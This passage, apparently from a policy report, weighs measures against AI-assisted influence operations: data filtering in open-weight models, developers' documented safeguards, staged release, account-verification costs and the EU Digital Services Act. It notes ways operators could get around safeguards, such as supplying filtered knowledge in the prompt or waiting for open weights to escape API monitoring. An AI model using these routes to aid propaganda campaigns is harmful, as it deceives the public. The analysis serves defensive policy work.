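A propagandist could also supply the missing material in the prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a model that could not answer questions about biological threats until it was given a textbook or scientific paper on them. Many operators already give models a few sample articles and a list of talking points, and they could do the same with a filtered model. Filtering might also make the model worse at recognising propaganda, a task defenders want it to perform.

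Filtering could still help with narrower skills used to run networks of fake accounts, such as getting around verification systems and hiding that the accounts share equipment. Instructions for these skills resemble technical material more closely. None of the experiments that Casper and colleagues review tests this idea. Much of the work of running such a network is also ordinary web automation, which a developer would not want to remove.

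Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025:

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Release in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace modified copies | 0 |

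Six years after GPT-2, none of the ten developers described a staged release, though they may have done more than they wrote down. A developer could offer a model through its own API for a few months before publishing the weights, and look for influence operations among the first users. Careful operators might wait until they could download the weights, but state-linked groups have kept using ChatGPT, which suggests that some would not wait.

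### Action against accounts and networks

Platforms can act against fake accounts without knowing which model wrote the posts. OpenAI's 2019 advice to look at metadata still holds because accounts that share equipment or post on a common schedule leave traces, no matter how well the model writes.

Making accounts more expensive may also achieve more than monitoring a closed model. The pro-Trump network that Linvill and Warren studied posted about 190 times per account. At that rate, a campaign of 10 million posts would need about 53,000 accounts. Verifying them by text message would cost about $14,000 in the United States and $260,000 in Japan, at the prices Cambridge researchers found. In the earlier example based on Musser's cost model, monitoring by a closed model's owner could add at most $86,000 to the cost of a campaign this size once the operator had a good open alternative. Japan's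 stricter rules for SIM cards would add nearly three times as much, compared with verification in the United States, whichever model the operator used.

Removing accounts works best when they are expensive to replace. Verifying 1,000 replacement accounts would cost about $4,900 in Japan, compared with $260 in the United States.

These sums are incomplete. Operators can register accounts with phone numbers from a cheaper country unless the platform checks where the numbers come from. Strict identity checks also burden honest people and can endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous. An account with hundreds of thousands of followers is worth far more than the price of verifying a new one, so finding one may hurt an operation more than deleting a thousand empty accounts.

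Some of the most successful operations do not depend on fake accounts. Storm-1516 used real influencers, and the campaign in the Central African Republic had a radio station, so removing accounts would not have stopped either. Journalists and researchers can expose who is behind such campaigns, and governments can sanction the people who pay for them, but influencers may keep spreading a story after it has been exposed.

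The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark that users took as a sign of a verified account. An influence operation could buy one to make its accounts look verified.

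The measures against fake accounts do not protect people from the platform's owner. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the largest platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to offer at least one version not based on profiling the user. The act leaves the choice to users, and most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's default feed.
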